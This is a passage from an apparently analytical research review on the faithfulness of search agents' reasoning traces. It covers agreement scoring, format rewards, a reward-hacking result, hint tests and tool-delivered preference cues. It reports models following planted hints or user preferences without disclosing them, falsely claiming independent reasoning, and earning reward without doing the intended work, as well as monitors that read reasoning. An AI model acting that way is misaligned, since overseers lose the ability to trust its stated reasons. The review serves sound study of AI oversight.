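The mathematics result fits this account. A model can't recall the answer to an unfamiliar calculation, so an error in the first step is more likely to carry through. Most multi-hop questions fall in between. The model may remember that Mack Rides is German, but for an obscure company it would have to rely on what it had just found and written.

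### Answers that are settled early

Okcu and colleagues also measured when the model settled on a move. They interrupted its reasoning at many points in 1,276 grid-world decisions and forced it to choose. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, with a median lead of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

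The first half of the reasoning did seem to matter. Early on, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess, and its preference changed six times on average before it settled. The inserted sentences showed that even a settled preference could still change.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a broader study of nine open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks, with 60 to 300 questions from each. They used the logit lens, a method that turns a model's internal state partway through its layers into a prediction of the next word. They counted a model as committed to the correct answer once this prediction gave it a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. Internal commitment and the text agreed on 61.9% of reasoning steps on average, but agreement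 varied widely between tasks. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 4% on a planning benchmark and 90% on a test of general knowledge.

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. In the largest, which made up 58.0% of about 168,000 detections, the model's internal answer had stabilised but the text continued as if the model were still deciding. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random point. This may be partly because the model has usually done more of its reasoning by then.

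Together with the earlier findings of Boppana and colleagues, this is good evidence that models often write reasoning they no longer need. It does not show that reasoning is useless, since Li and colleagues found that writing it out tended to help most on the tasks where the timing matched worst, although much of that pattern comes from the planning benchmark.

Tests of a search agent should also measure when its next query is determined, not when its final answer is. The answer may depend on the last page the agent retrieves, but the next query may be determined before the model starts writing the thought. Forcing the agent to produce a query before the thought, and again after it, would show how often the thought changed the query.

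### Thoughts from earlier steps

A thought may also influence the agent several steps later if it is still in the context. The original ReAct keeps every thought there, but the Qwen models that Mouseli and Moayedi used drop earlier reasoning at each new turn by default. A log can therefore contain thoughts that the model could no longer read when it chose later actions.

In the file system, deleting all of Qwen3-8B's earlier reasoning raised the rate of forbidden commands by only half a percentage point over eight turns, as long as the model still reasoned afresh at each turn. Switching off the current reasoning as well raised the rate by another 21 points. Earlier reasoning was more useful in runs of sixteen turns, where keeping it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

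Outdated thoughts can also mislead the model. In 75 test cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but the file was locked afterward. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if the note was still there, and in 10 if it was not.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested deletion on 260 more realistic tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. After each step by their agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a program deleted up to 80% of the reasoning blocks, choosing those most predictable to a second model, but kept every action and tool result. The average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, so the agent could do without most of its earlier reasoning.

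The result depended on whether the same information existed elsewhere. When a conclusion appeared only in the agent's reasoning, the agent later had to work something out again, reason further or change its plan in 67.3% of cases. When the conclusion was already in a file, a tool result or some other lasting record, the figure was 36.2%. This suggests that a thought that compares three possible makers and rules out two would be harder to replace than one that only repeats the name "Mack Rides" from a retrieved page.

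### The missing experiment on search queries

In IRCoT and Self-Ask, the model's text is itself the search query, so no experiment is needed to show that it affects the search. *AgentIR* (2026) extends this to agents that write their queries separately from their thoughts, by sending the search tool both the thought and the query. In its example, an ordinary search tool would respond to a query about a studio with video game companies, but the thought makes clear that the agent is looking for a composer. Editing the thought could therefore change the results even if the query stayed the same.

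In ReAct and Search-R1, the model is free to write a query that ignores its thought. The existing studies come close to testing how often it does so, but each changes something else:

- *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares a tool-using agent with its reasoning switched on and off. In some cases the reasoning latched onto a guess from memory, and the agent searched for confirmation of the guess. Without reasoning, it sent a neutral query and succeeded in one search. These are selected failures, and they don't show how often reasoning changes a query.
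- *R²-Searcher* (2026) removes the reasoning section from a trained search agent, which lowers its performance by 6–7%. But the agent then summarises what it has found in another section, so some of the reasoning simply moves.
- *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes documents from the results of a ReAct-style Wikipedia agent and runs it again. This measures what a document contributes to later queries, not what a thought contributes.
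- *When Failures Propagate* (2026) plants a fault at a chosen search step and watches whether the agent recovers, which again tests the search process and not the thought.

The scripted cue in SynPlanResearch-R1's training runs is the closest thing to an inserted thought, but the model also had a plan in its prompt, so the cue's separate effect on its actions is unknown. ReAct's only edited example was a game, not a search task.

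As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have changed a search agent's own thoughts, held the retrieved text fixed and measured the change in its queries. Mouseli and Moayedi's swap could be adapted for this:

1. Make two copies of the Lost Gravity page that differ only in the maker, Mack Rides or Intamin.
2. Let the agent read each copy and write its thought, then stop it before the query.
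3. Exchange the two thoughts and have the agent write only the query, many times for each combination.
4. Run the same test with no thought, with filler of the same length and with a reworded version of the right thought.
5. Let some of the runs continue to an answer, to see whether the agent notices the conflict and recovers.

The agent reads a page that names Mack Rides, then receives a thought about Intamin. The thought is driving the search if the agent next searches for Intamin, and the page is if it searches for Mack Rides. A few hundred questions would be enough to detect an effect as large as those in the file system.

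In the other interventions, thoughts affect the model's actions most when it acts straight after them, when they state what to do and when the choice is still open. Their effect is also larger when they contain a conclusion found nowhere else in the context. They matter less when the model already has a firm answer, can correct an error in later reasoning or can read the same fact in a tool result. Such a test might therefore find that a thought that only copies a name from the latest page has little effect on a two-hop question, while one that chooses between several leads decides the whole search. This prediction extrapolates from games, file commands and exam questions, and the models in the clearest experiments had 20 billion parameters or fewer.

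## Do thoughts, queries, retrieved text and answers agree?

Editing an agent's thoughts requires access to the model while it runs. Someone who has only a finished trace can instead check whether its neighbouring parts agree, which is simpler. For the Lost Gravity question, a thought that the maker's country is unknown should lead to a query about the maker. Once the search returns a page about Mack Rides, the next thought should use that page, and the answer "Germany" should follow from the last thought.

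In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues turned these three expectations into scores for search agents. They say the scores measure faithfulness, but "agreement" is a better word because the scores are based only on the text of the trace, not on what produced it.

### How to score each link

| Link | Question | Main scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | Does the query follow from the thought just before it? | Judge model | Entailment model |
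| Retrieved text to thought | Does the next thought use what the search returned? | Judge model | Smaller model trained to imitate a judge |
| Thought to answer | Does the last thought support the answer? | String match | Entailment model |

An entailment model classifies whether one text implies another. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both parts and outputs 1 or 0. The string match checks whether the words of the answer appear in the last thought.

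All of these checks are rough. Entailment models learn from pairs of statements, and a query such as "Mack Rides" isn't a statement that a thought could imply. For the answer "Germany", the string match would fail the thought "Mack Rides is a German company" because it doesn't contain the word "Germany", but would pass the thought "the answer can't be Germany".

The judge's instructions for the middle link are looser than the definition they are based on. Xu and colleagues define a good thought as a valid summary of the newly retrieved text or a valid deduction from it, but they instruct the judge to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. A thought that placed Mack Rides in Austria, contradicting the retrieved page, would fail the definition but could pass the judge's check.

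One of Xu and colleagues' examples shows the difference. Search-R1 was asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband and found a page about the banker Walter E. Sachs, which names his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. In its next thought, the model noted that the results were mostly about Walter Sachs but claimed that they contained nothing about her husband. It then repeated the same search and answered "partner", which was Walter's position at Goldman Sachs. Xu and colleagues rightly present this as a failure to use the retrieved text, but the model does consider the page in its thought, so a judge that took the prompt literally could have passed it.

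### How well the scorers agree

Two scorers can often give the same label by chance, especially if most labels are positive. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The results below are for Search-R1 on HotpotQA.

| Link | Main scorer | Second scorer | Same label (%) | Kappa |
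|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | 0.817 | 0.767 | 83.1 | 0.133 |
| Retrieved text to thought | 0.564 | 0.575 | 84.7 | 0.666 |
| Thought to answer | 0.774 | 0.461 | 68.0 | 0.385 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to the uneven mix of labels. That can't fully explain the kappa of 0.133, because the other numbers in that row give a kappa of about 0.49. They may have calculated the figures on different sets of examples.

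The scorers' results differ most for the answer. The last thought supports 77% of answers by string match and 46% by the entailment model. Xu and colleagues read some of the disputed cases and found that the entailment model often rejected sensible pairs because the answers were short, so they kept the string match.

The agreement on the middle link is less reassuring than it looks, because the smaller model and the judge may well make the same mistakes. The smaller model learned from labels by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the judge is a later Claude model.

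The choice of scorer matters even more for other agents. For the 3-billion-parameter version of DeSA, another search agent, the judge gave a thought-to-query score of 0.361 on HotpotQA, while the entailment model gave 0.636. The two scorers gave the same label less than half of the time.

### The weak link between evidence and thought

The next table compares agents with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, using the main scorer for each link.

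| Agent | Exact match | Thought to query | Retrieved text to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch, base model | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| ReSearch, instruction-following | 0.435 | 0.715 | 0.567 | 0.846 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

The link from retrieved text to thought has the lowest score in every row except the second. An auditor would most want this link to be strong, because it is where outside evidence should enter the reasoning. For Search-R1, the judge found that about 44% of the thoughts after a search did not take the results into account.

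Some searches return nothing relevant, and a thought that moves on to a better query may then be sensible. The judge's prompt does not separate these cases from those in which the model overlooked the answer, so the result doesn't mean that the model ignored 44% of the useful evidence.

DeSA's thought-to-query score is 0.256, which contradicts Xu and colleagues' conclusion that all the agents they tested have high scores. DeSA is almost as accurate as Search-R1, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well the parts of a trace agree.

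### The effect of a format reward

The second row of the table gives stronger evidence of this, because both versions of Search-R1 come from the same base model. The original reward depends only on the answer. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* describes a version that also rewards correct use of the tags. For models with 7 billion parameters, the rewards were:

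| | Tags correct | Tags incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer | 0.4 | 0 |

The format checker counts the opening and closing tags and checks their order. It requires a *think* block after each search result and before the next query or answer, but accepts any content inside the block, or none. The reward therefore pushes the model to include a *think* block at each step but gives it no reason to put anything useful there.

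With this reward, exact match on HotpotQA barely changed, from 0.433 to 0.436. But the score for using retrieved text fell from 0.564 to 0.236, and the score for supporting the answer fell from 0.774 to 0.122. In a second evaluation, these scores fell from 0.614 to 0.364 and from 0.803 to 0.235. On Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google, the last thought contained the answer only 3% of the time, compared with 81% for the original version.

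Xu and colleagues read the traces and found that the model often did not discuss the retrieved documents. After a search result, it wrote again that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and searched again. It tended to repeat this until it ran out of searches and had to answer. In its last thought, the model still described the question as open, so that thought could not support any answer.

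The model could still answer correctly because it could read the name directly in the passages that remained in its context. This fits the earlier evidence that models can combine facts from a prompt without written reasoning. The trace had become much less coherent without losing accuracy in the answers, so a developer who compared the two versions only by exact match would not have noticed the change.

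The thought-to-query score stayed high throughout, at 0.827. However, a thought can score high just by stating the next query. For example, "I need to find X" agrees perfectly with a search for X, even if the last three results already contained X.

This compares two trained models, so it can't establish that every format reward has this effect. But developers have a good reason to use such rewards. For a base model with 3 billion parameters, the format reward raised average exact match over seven datasets from 0.303 to 0.389. Xu and colleagues did not measure agreement in that smaller model.

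### Rewarding agreement

If a reward can make a trace less coherent, another reward might make it more so. Xu and colleagues call their training method VERITAS. In its full version, the reward for a run is

*r* = 1.0 · EM + 0.05 · *U* + 0.02 · *S*

where EM is exact match, *U* is the score for using retrieved text and *S* is the score for supporting the answer. They left out the thought-to-query link, because Search-R1 already did well on it and another term would have made training harder to tune. If *U* and *S* run from 0 to 1, a perfectly coherent run with a wrong answer earns only 0.07, far less than the 0.4 that the format reward gives for tidy tags. Weights above 0.05 lowered accuracy.

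During the first pass through the training data, only the answer counts toward the reward. The weights on the agreement rewards then rise steadily over the next half pass and stay at their full values.

The scores below are averages over seven datasets.

| Training reward | Exact match | Uses retrieved text | Last thought supports answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
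| Answer and use of retrieved text | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Answer and support for the answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| All three | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

Accuracy was highest when the reward included the use of retrieved text but left out the third term. Three training runs with this reward reached accuracies of 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, so the new method's result is stable, but the comparison relies on a single baseline model.

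The results for individual datasets don't support very well Xu and colleagues' argument that better reasoning led to better answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score for using retrieved text rose only from 0.349 to 0.354, but exact match rose from 0.381 to 0.423. On Natural Questions, that score rose from 0.762 to 0.933, while exact match rose only from 0.482 to 0.486. If better use of the text caused the gain in accuracy, we would expect exact match to rise more where the use of text improved more.

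Another problem is that Xu and colleagues used the same model to reward the agent and to measure its improvement. The judge was too slow and expensive to score every training run, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels to do it. The rise from 0.608 to 0.697 is therefore in the score that the agent was trained to increase. They say that their evaluation avoids this circularity, but their explanation applies to the earlier comparison of existing agents, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged.

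To check the reward model, one of the paper's authors labelled 100 examples. The reward model gave the same label for 91 of them, with a kappa of 0.819, which is good agreement and better than that of either Claude model. However, the examples came from ordinary Search-R1 runs, so the check doesn't cover agents trained to score well on the reward model. Those agents may produce thoughts that the reward model accepts but a person would reject.

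One result in the table avoids this problem. Rewarding only the use of retrieved text also raised the score for supporting the answer, from 0.808 to 0.869. That score came from a string match and was not part of the reward, so the increase is decent evidence that the traces became more coherent in some real way, although the score fell on three of the seven datasets.

### Rewards that start too early

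When Xu and colleagues rewarded the use of retrieved text from the first step of training, the score for using it rose further, to 0.766, but exact match was only 0.433, barely above the original Search-R1's 0.431. They call this reward hacking, which means that a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. The model's behaviour also became more uniform, and they suggest that the early reward stopped it from trying different ways to search.

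The lower accuracy is consistent with hacking but doesn't prove it. The model might really have used the retrieved text more but learned to search less well. The results also varied by dataset. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the early reward raised the use of retrieved text to 0.595, compared with 0.354 for the phased version, and exact match was slightly higher too. Reading a sample of the traces without relying on the reward model would help show whether the thoughts contained real deductions or only mentioned the documents.

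### Stated decisions in a poker game

In search tasks, it is hard to say what a model should have concluded from a page. This is easier in poker, because a program can calculate a reference action for each decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used this to examine separately whether an agent carries out its stated decision and whether that decision follows from its reasoning.

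For the first question, Wang extracted the agent's decision in two ways. One program searched the agent's prose for phrases such as "should raise". The other read a labelled line where the agent had to state its decision.

| Model | Mismatch, decision guessed from prose (%) | Mismatch, labelled decision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not measurable | 1.4 |

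Nearly all of the apparent mismatch came from how the first program read the prose. An agent thinking aloud mentions several options, and the program often picked one the agent had rejected. The program also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. DeepSeek's figure covers only the 62% of responses that included the label.

The low mismatch is not very surprising, since the agents write the action soon after the label and can copy it. It shows that the agents did what they had just said they would do, but not that the reasoning before the label led to the decision.

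To test the reasoning, Wang had Haiku write its equity (its estimated chance of winning) and its pot odds (the cost of staying in the hand divided by the pot including that payment), then a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (pay to stay in without raising).

Among the cases where all four lines were readable, Haiku's action differed from the reference action in 653. Its equity estimate was badly wrong in 37.8% of these errors, and another 28.8% were close calls. In the remaining 33.4%, the inputs were reasonable but the decision contradicted the rule. An earlier version of the paper gave this last figure as 65%. The same share was only 8% for DeepSeek, so the problem varies a lot between models.

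In one case, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents." Of the contradictions, 99.5% were cautious in this way. If Haiku had been bad at comparing numbers, it should have made mistakes in both directions. In a separate test, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the contradictions from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

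Wang describes these cases as the agent misapplying its own rule, but the prompt dictated the rule and Haiku only had to copy it. The rule is also a crude guide to poker, and a human player might well give a weak hand against several opponents as a reason not to raise. Haiku's decision contradicts the labelled lines but agrees with the sentence after them, so whether the trace is consistent depends on which part a scorer reads.

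Search agents should likewise state their next step in a fixed form. Before a query, the agent could write a line such as "Missing: the country of Mack Rides", which a program could compare with the query without interpreting a whole paragraph. The extra line might change how the agent behaves, as Wang acknowledges for the poker format.

Scorers can disagree about faithfulness when they apply different standards. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three scorers on the same 10,276 responses in which a model had followed a misleading hint. They rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the responses as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under the most lenient scorer and seventh under the strictest. Young attributes the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and treating it as a reason for the answer. The same ambiguity affects the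 search agents' judge when it rates whether a thought "considers" a page.

### Agreement and influence

A model that already remembers the answer could still search, summarise the Mack Rides page correctly and answer "Germany". All three links would pass, although neither the page nor the thoughts affected the answer. A link can also fail even when the retrieved text did affect the answer. The version of Search-R1 with the format reward scored very badly, but it probably took many of its answers from passages that its thoughts didn't mention.

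Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, tried to measure influence more directly. They calculate how likely the model was to write its next thought and query, then repeat the calculation with the latest search result hidden:

score = [log *p*(*a* | *h*, *E*) − log *p*(*a* | *h*, *E* hidden)] ÷ *m*

Here *a* is the thought and query the model wrote, *m* is their length in tokens, *h* is the earlier part of the run and *E* is the retrieved text. A positive score means the retrieved text made this thought and query more likely. A score near zero means the model would probably have written much the same without the text.

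Using this score as a reward had mixed effects. The percentages below are for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Runs that relied on supporting text (%) | Runs that relied on irrelevant text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| Influence only | 48.5 | 28.9 |
| Both | 60.7 | 9.1 |

Rewarding influence alone made the model rely more on everything it retrieved, including text that didn't help. The model needed the answer reward to become selective. These percentages come from a judge model, GPT-5.5, which read the finished traces and inferred from their wording what each run relied on. They therefore also measure how the trace reads, even though the reward tests influence.

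The hiding test also treats the thought and the query as one block. It can show that a page about Mack Rides affected the pair, but not that the thought led to the query. To test that, researchers could hide the thought and score the query alone. This would resemble the swap experiment proposed earlier but take less work.

Training makes agreement harder to interpret. Claude wrote thoughts for Zeng and colleagues to justify actions the agent had already taken, so those thoughts should score very well on agreement with the query. A reward for agreement has a similar effect, because a run gets a higher reward whenever the scorer rates its text as consistent, whatever produced the answer. After such training, a high agreement score is weaker evidence of how an agent works than the same score from an agent without that training.

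## Does the trace disclose what moved the answer?

Comparing the parts of a trace can't reveal an influence that none of them mentions, such as the friend's guess in the Lost Gravity example. So researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it.

### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the program saves the answer.
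2. The model gets the same question with a hint toward a wrong option. One hint is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the run counts as influenced. The program sets all other runs aside.
4. A classifier reads the reasoning in the influenced runs and decides whether the model acknowledged the hint.

The result is a single rate:

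acknowledgement rate = influenced runs that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced runs

The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the change in the answer. A model whose answers vary between runs could still give the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so a random guess is unlikely to match the hint.

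Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and showed that planted biases, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options, influenced models' answers but were not mentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

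Training a model to give correct answers can teach it to use hints without mentioning them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with hints. About 75% of the hints were correct, so copying them would score about 75%. During training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but the rate at which it mentioned hints stayed low and unstable. Search-R1's reward could likewise favour a model that adopts users' guesses without saying so, if those guesses are usually right.

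### Results for open-weight models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and classified the hint as acknowledged in 69.7% of these runs, far above the 2025 rates. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

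In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the runs where it influenced the answer, nearly double the 39% in Anthropic's earlier test. The increase isn't good evidence that the model became more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge probably applied a broader standard. Even at the higher rate, DeepSeek-R1 failed to acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of those runs.

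Disclosure also depends on which text the reader sees. In the keyword study described earlier, Young found hint-related words far more often in the reasoning than in the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was an extreme case, with such words appearing in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a search agent gets most of its text from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this difference matters. Its evaluation, FACE-Eval, has 5,100 samples, of which 5,000 contain a cue about the user's preferences and 100 contain none.

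One scenario is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue might show that the user is conservative. Other cues concern the user's ethics, expertise, attitude to equality or trust in authority. Some cues summarize the preference directly, while others are raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer it. The program puts the cue in either the user's message or a tool result, with the same wording in both.

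A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the reasoning without the answer and records whether the model wrote that it would tailor its answer to the user's preference. Mentioning the preference, as in "The user seems conservative," doesn't count unless the model also writes that it will take this into account. Separately, the judge reads the answer without the reasoning and records whether the answer takes the user's side.

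Gema and colleagues calculate three rates:

- The *cue-following rate* (CFR) is the share of cued runs in which the answer follows the preference.
- The *verbalized commitment rate* (VCR) is the share of those cue-following answers for which the model wrote down its decision to tailor the answer.
- The *unverbalized adoption rate* (UAR) is the share of all cued runs in which the answer follows the preference but the model did not write down that decision.

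The third rate follows from the other two:

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

They count only runs in which the model takes a stance in its answer but took no firm position without the cue. The invented numbers below illustrate the rates for 100 such runs.

| Example | Answers that follow the cue | Of these, decision written down | CFR | VCR | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue in the user's message | 60 | 42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
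| Cue in a tool result | 50 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Tool result that the model mostly ignores | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The last row has the worst disclosure but the fewest undisclosed cases, because the cue seldom affects the answer at all.

All 15 open-weight models had a lower VCR when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also had a lower VCR for raw material than for a direct summary. VCR was therefore lowest for raw material from a tool, the condition most like a retrieved web page.

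The gaps in UAR were smaller but in the same direction for all 15 models, ranging from 0.03 for the smallest Gemma 4 model to 0.21 for Qwen 3.5-27B. OLMo had a very large gap in VCR but rarely followed cues from tools, so its results resemble the last row of the table.

Gema and colleagues then told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the UAR gap on seven models and widened it on four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. On GLM 5.2 and two DeepSeek V4 models, the instruction had the desired effect of reducing undisclosed use of tool results. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

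A monitor model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the finished transcripts and scored how much each answer was tailored to the user. For cues in the user's message, it did slightly better when it could read the reasoning as well as the answer. For cues from tools, reading the reasoning had no detectable benefit. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, did better with the reasoning for both kinds of cue, perhaps because it could infer less from the answer alone.

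### How far FACE-Eval applies to search agents

In FACE-Eval, Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call and its result in advance, and the model continued from a lookup it had not chosen to make. A real search agent has usually just written what it hopes to find, so it might refer to the result more readily. The test also has only one tool call, so it provides little evidence about disclosure over a long run.

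The cues in FACE-Eval were preferences on contested questions, not facts. When a page names Mack Rides as the maker of Lost Gravity, the page *should* affect the answer, and the log already contains it, so little is lost if the model doesn't write that it will rely on the page. FACE-Eval is more relevant to influences readers would not expect, such as a page's political slant or a note about what the user wants to hear. A test closer to search would give the agent a wrong hint about a fact.

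Treating every matching answer as an effect of the cue is also a problem, because each scenario has cues for two opposite sides and an answer can match one by coincidence. The model then has nothing to disclose. Averaged over all the models, CFR was 0.58 for direct summaries in the user's message and 0.43 for raw material from a tool. If tool cues had less influence, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matching answers, and VCR would fall even if the models were just as likely to disclose a cue that did influence them. This could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, since UAR was also higher for tools on every model.

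Tailoring an answer to a preference takes little step-by-step reasoning, so the models may not have needed to write about the preference. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ on tasks where the model must work through the cue in several steps. Multi-hop search is closer to such a task, at least for facts the model must carry from one page to the next.

### Leaving something out and misreporting

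Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result on three sets of multi-step reasoning questions, though without a search tool. Three small models did not acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it influenced the answer. They then ran other tests on the same reasoning chains, in addition to the mediation experiment described earlier.

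In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of chains passed in many settings, and up to 60% passed for one Llama model. In another test, they altered the model's weights to make it forget one reasoning step at a time. They counted a chain as faithful if forgetting any single step changed the answer, and at least half of the Llama model's eligible chains passed.

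These results show that many of the chains affected the answer, but not that they disclosed the hint. If an undisclosed hint shaped the reasoning and the reasoning produced the answer, the chain can pass the ellipsis test because of that hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model might mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* hint-following responses would acknowledge the hint:

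faithful@*k* = average of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that acknowledged the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For the professor hint, one Gemma model reached almost 0.9 with 16 responses, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints placed in metadata or marked with black squares, extra responses made little difference to these models' scores.

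A rising curve is weaker support for their view than it seems. If a model mentions the hint at random in 10% of responses, it has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random disclosure should produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But if the model mentions a metadata hint in only 0.1% of responses, the chance over 16 responses is under 2%, and the curve would look flat. Different starting rates alone could therefore explain the different curves. An auditor also normally has only the trace that came with the answer, without 16 alternatives to check.

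Their judge was also poor at recognising acknowledgement. Only 36% of the chains it marked as acknowledging a hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did acknowledge one. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and forgetting tests on chains that contained no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

Leaving a hint out of the trace doesn't make the written steps false. With search agents, a complete log can fill some of the gaps. The log of the Lost Gravity run, for example, includes the friend's guess in the user's message, so an auditor could remove the guess and run the question again. A false reason does more damage than an omission because it leads the auditor to check the wrong cause.

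### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Another reply is that the measured rates depend on the classifier. The three classifiers Young compared disagreed much more about some hints than others. The table shows results from the most lenient classifier, which combines keyword patterns with a panel of three judge models, and from Claude Sonnet 4, which is stricter.

| Hint | Lenient classifier (%) | Strict judge (%) | Kappa |
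|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 | 0.11 |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 | 0.36 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4 | 79.4 | 0.35 |
| The answer the grading program expects | 80.6 | 77.7 | 0.42 |

For the professor's opinion, agreement between the lenient and strict classifiers was barely better than chance. In 883 cases only the lenient classifier found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only the strict one did.

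In one of Young's examples, a model writes that the professor suggested B, then that it has analysed the chemistry and also arrives at B. The lenient classifier accepts this because the model mentions the professor, but the strict judge rejects it because the model presents the professor's view as irrelevant to its conclusion.

Young considers both readings defensible, but the strict one is more useful to an auditor. In every case compared, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. A reader would know about the professor but still be misled about what changed the answer.

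Measured acknowledgement rates depend on the classifier, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between studies, such as DeepSeek-R1's 39% and 74.8%. Under the lenient classifier, its rate was 94.8%. But even that classifier found no acknowledgement in 17.4% of influenced runs overall.

It is also less of a problem for FACE-Eval's main result, which compares the same model under the same judge in two conditions. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave higher VCR figures for every model but reproduced the main findings. But both judges used the same instructions, so they could share a bias about how models refer to tool results. Young had no human labels to show which of his classifiers was most accurate.

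### Asking the model afterwards

If the model leaves an influence out of its reasoning, a user might ask about it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this with 11 models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models mentioned a hint without prompting in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time.

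The gap doesn't show that the models hid anything. The 20.7% figure covers all trials, including those in which the hint had no effect and the model had little reason to mention it. When Mehta asked the follow-up question, the model could presumably find the hint by looking back at the original question, so its ability to identify the hint doesn't show that it had used it.

Mehta also told the models in advance to report any hints. They appeared to do so every time, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. Both figures are doubtful because the program searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so a model that wrote that it found no hints could be counted as reporting one.

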